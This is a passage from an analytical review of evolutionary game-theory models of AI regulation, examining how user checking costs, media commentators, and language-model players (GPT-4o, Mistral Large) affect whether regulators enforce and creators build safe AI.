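Full safety lasts in the model because users check whether the regulator enforces the rules before they adopt AI. In this version of the game, Alalawi and colleagues let users either check first or refuse AI. Their baseline game also lets users adopt AI without checking, as many real users surely do. Restoring that option weakens the result considerably.

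### Users who trust without checking

In TCC every regulator enforces, so users who check and users who don't all adopt the same safe systems and all earn 4. Checking brings no advantage there, and if it costs anything, users do better without it. Let k be the cost of a check. The advantage of unconditional over conditional trust is then

k + b_U(1 − z)(y + ε(1 − y)).

When all regulators enforce, z = 1 and the expression reduces to k. If ε > 0, the expression is never negative, so unconditional trust is at least as good as conditional trust whatever creators and regulators do. If ε < 0, conditional trust can earn more, but only once the protection has failed, when some regulators are lax and many creators are unsafe.

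Regulators need some users to keep checking. Suppose that every creator is safe, a share q of users trust conditionally and the rest trust unconditionally. A regulator who stops enforcing saves c_R but loses b_R whenever it meets a conditional user, so enforcement pays only if

q > c_R/b_R.

The threshold share of conditional users is 0.5/4, or one eighth, with low-cost regulation, and three quarters if c_R = 3. The low-cost figure is encouraging in one way, because seven out of eight users could free-ride on the one who is vigilant. But nothing in the payoffs keeps the share above the threshold.

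The table shows the effect in populations of 100 with low-cost regulation and free checks, assuming that a user who experiments is equally likely to try either of the other two strategies. The figures are calculated from the model's transition probabilities, not taken from the paper.

| Setting | Time in full safety, without unconditional trust | Time in full safety, with unconditional trust | Main alternative |
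|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, no reward | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | TDD, 99% |
| ε = 0.5, b_fo = 2 | Over 99.9% | 55% | The reward cycle |
| ε = −0.5, no reward | 99.9% | 40% | NDD, 49% |

In the first row, users in TCC drift into unconditional trust by chance. Regulators then stop enforcing, and creators stop building safely. Conditional trust can't easily return, because a user who switched to it in TDD would give up an unsafe system that is still worth 2. In the last row, the unsafe system does harm, so users leave it and the market can become safe again.

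Even a small checking cost makes conditional trust harder to maintain and to establish. At k = 0.1, the chance that unconditional trust takes over among conditional users in TCC rises from 1% to 1.6%. In NDD, where conditional trust has to start spreading, its chance of replacing refusal falls from 1% to 0.6%.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study users who can stop checking. They define trust as checking less often, and their users meet the same creator for ten rounds. Some users always adopt and some never do. A third kind checks every round and adopts only if the creator was safe the round before. The other two kinds start the same way, but one relaxes after three safe rounds and the other gives up on the creator after three unsafe ones. Each then checks only a quarter of the time.

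Unlike conditional users in the original model, these users check the creator directly and can stop buying if it is unsafe. With a benefit of 4 per sale and a safety cost of 0.5, a safe creator earns 3.5 a round from a user who checks. An unsafe creator sells to that user only once in ten rounds, averaging about 0.4 a round. Losing the customer can therefore deter a creator even when the fine is too small to do so.

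Bashir and colleagues tested this with a fine of 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When the checking cost was low, all creators in their very large populations soon became safe. With a checking cost of 0.5, behaviour oscillated. Users stopped checking once creators were safe, creators took advantage of this, and more careful users then spread again. At a checking cost of 1, users stopped checking, creators stopped being safe, and the market ended close to NDD.

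Bashir and colleagues prove that safe AI with unconditional adoption is stable when the fine exceeds the extra cost of safety. That condition doesn't depend on the cost of checking, though checking costs affect whether the market reaches that state. The model fines every unsafe system that a user adopts and has no regulators who could stop enforcing, so it can't show why a regulator would keep enforcing once users had stopped checking. Creators also choose safety in the original baseline game if all regulators are forced to enforce and all users adopt, since u > c_P.

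Learning simulations by Bashir and colleagues suggest one way that some users could stay careful. They replaced imitation with trial and error, so that each player learned from its own results and sometimes picked a strategy at random. When a check cost 2, creators became unsafe if players chose at random 1% of the time, but 56% of creators were still safe if players did so 10% of the time, because constant experimentation kept some users careful. The finite model of the original game assumes that experiments are rare. More frequent experiments might help there too, since a careful minority of one eighth would be enough.

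### Where users get their information

Conditional users in the original model know at no cost and without error whether a regulator enforces. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) add a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists, to inform users. Commentators can investigate at a cost or guess, and guesses are wrong half the time in the paper's simulations. They gain reputation from a correct recommendation and lose it from a wrong one. Users either follow the recommendation or refuse AI. The paper went online in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on 30 April 2026, according to the University of Stirling's record.

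Balabanova and colleagues compare commentators who investigate creators with commentators who investigate regulators. If reliable commentators investigate creators, an unsafe creator makes no sales, and building safely is profitable as long as a sale is worth more than the cost of safety. The market settles in TCD, where regulators stop enforcing but users still get safe AI. If commentators investigate regulators instead, users know which regulators enforce but not which creators are safe. Enforcement is still necessary, and TCC requires the same two conditions as before, u > c_P and b_R > c_R.

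In the model, watching creators works better than watching regulators because it keeps AI safe even when enforcement costs more than regulators earn. The comparison slightly favors watching creators, however, because it assumes both kinds of investigation cost the same. Reading a regulator's audit reports is probably much cheaper than testing an advanced AI system.

Either arrangement also needs commentators to keep investigating. When all users follow recommendations, investigation pays if

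c_I < p_w(b_I + c_w),

where c_I is its cost, p_w the chance that a guess is wrong, b_I the reputation gained from being right and c_w the reputation lost from being wrong. With p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, an investigation costing 0.5 pays for any positive b_I, while one costing 5 needs b_I to exceed 9. Balabanova and colleagues find that factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases when commentators have little reputation to gain or lose.

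The condition depends on guesses being wrong at a fixed rate, which is hard to believe once a market has become safe. A commentator who recommended every product would then always be right without investigating. If commentators could do this, they would lose their reason to investigate in TCC, just as users lose their reason to check.

A simpler model without regulators allows both unconditional trust and imperfect information. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues let users always adopt, always refuse, pay for good media or follow free media that are no better than a coin toss. Good media identify a creator correctly 90% of the time in the standard case. The user gains 0.4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and the creator earns 0.4 from each sale.

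Cooperation, meaning that creators build safely and users adopt, collapses when good media cost users more than about 0.35 or safety costs creators more than about 0.25. Even if every creator is safe, a user who reads good media gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on average before paying for the information, so refusing AI is better if the information costs more than that. Cooperation also collapses when reports are too inaccurate. At a safety cost of 0.1, reports must be right more than 62.5% of the time for safe building to be worthwhile, even if every user follows them.

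Below these limits the market often cycles. Once good media have made creators safe, users save money by adopting without reading anything, and unsafe creators return until good media are worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran the equations for very large populations from 1,172,286 starting points, and 38.6% of the runs ended with every creator unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. In simulations of 100 users and 50 creators, the market could leave that state because users and creators occasionally tried other strategies.

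This is some of the most useful evidence on the original result because it relaxes two of that result's assumptions together. In it, media can keep AI fairly safe without any regulator, but a cycle replaces the original model's stable full safety, for much the same reason as in the calculation above.

### Players who follow their payoffs

Players in the evolutionary model imitate each other based only on payoffs. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, which Teesside University dates to 11 April 2025, replaces these players with language models. Three copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, play the user, the creator and the regulator. They are given the payoffs but can't communicate. The experiments cover ε = −0.1 and ε = 0.2, enforcement costs of 0.5 and 5, a range of regulator rewards, and games of one or ten rounds. The main text reports how often each outcome occurred but not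 the number of games played, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are noise.

Conditional trust had opposite effects on the two models in one-round games.

| Rules of the game | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, cheap enforcement | Mostly refusal, with some TCC at ε = 0.2 | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Unconditional trust, expensive enforcement | Mostly refusal | Mostly TCC |
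| Conditional trust, cheap enforcement | More trust and compliance | Mostly NDD |
| Conditional trust, expensive enforcement | More trust and compliance, with some defection | Mostly NDD |

The evolutionary model predicts TCC under conditional trust when enforcement costs are low, and little trust when they are high and unsafe AI does harm. GPT-4o matches only the first prediction, and Mistral Large only the second.

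GPT-4o's agreement was also fragile. When the researchers gave one of the three players a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, most of the games with conditional trust, cheap enforcement and ε = −0.1 ended in NDD. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's creators and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while its users showed little trust throughout. Mistral Large's players became less cooperative at first, then more cooperative again. The preprint contradicts itself on what conditional trust did in these longer games. According to its results section, Mistral Large mostly reached TCC, but according to its discussion, users wouldn't trust.

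These simulations test the game's payoffs more than its evolutionary dynamics. In the evolutionary model, members of three populations copy more successful neighbours, whereas in the simulations three players each read a payoff table and pick an option. The simulations also provide little evidence about people. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have learned real attitudes to AI and its regulators from its training data, but only as a hypothesis.

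Both language models are now old, and newer ones might play differently. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in other strategic games and still found large differences between models. Evidence from people would be more valuable. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes future experiments on the decisions of AI companies, regulators and users.

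### Other limits

Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives each player very few choices. Users can't choose between AI systems, and creators can't move to a country with lighter rules. They suggest modelling regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, where creators move to blocs whose rules suit them and regulators imitate more successful blocs.

Alalawi and colleagues also say that the model doesn't fully capture the race between AI companies. This probably makes safe development look easier than it is. In a race, a creator that builds safely can lose its lead as well as paying the direct expense, which amounts to a larger c_P. Once c_P exceeds the fine of 1.5, TCC is no longer stable, however carefully users check regulators. Finally, the paper calls for testing the model against real behaviour.

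Among the assumptions that receive less attention in the paper, the most important is that regulators earn money only when users adopt AI. A public agency with a fixed budget would lose nothing if conditional users didn't adopt AI, so the second remedy would fail. Conditional trust could still work if a loss of public confidence led to budget cuts or dismissals, but b_R would then represent a political penalty rather than income from adoption.

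Imitation also poorly describes how a single national agency makes decisions, which would depend more on its leadership, its legal duties and the government that funds it.

TCC would not require perfect detection. If an enforcing regulator caught an unsafe creator with probability d, the expected fine would be du, and TCC would need du > c_P. With the standard numbers, regulators would have to catch only a little over a third of unsafe creators. False accusations would be a separate problem, because they would punish safe creators too.

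A more serious gap is that unsafe AI in the model harms only the person who uses it. A company might profit from a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants. In the model, that tool would be unsafe but still worth using, so users would adopt it, and TDD would look better than NDD even if the applicants lost more than the company gained. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their media model.

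*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) does include harm to a wider community. In that model, an AI system that seeks users' approval competes with one that audits its own actions for harm, and users gradually learn from each other's experience. The self-auditing system can displace the other if enough users adopt it before shared resources run out. But if its audit measures the wrong things, the community gets stuck with a system that makes it worse off. The regulator is only implicit, so the model doesn't test whether enforcement lasts. The model suggests that users need to know what an audit measures as well as whether it took place.

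Lewis-Sandy is unusual among the follow-up authors in working outside the group that wrote the original paper. The Anh Han and several of his co-authors also wrote *Trust or Check?*, both media papers and the language-model study. These papers reuse many of the same payoffs and methods, so their agreement is weaker support than the same findings from separate teams would be. Other researchers use similar designs. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models government regulators, AI companies and users in a three-party evolutionary game, but its users decide whether to adopt AI-generated information, so it does not directly test conditional trust in regulators.
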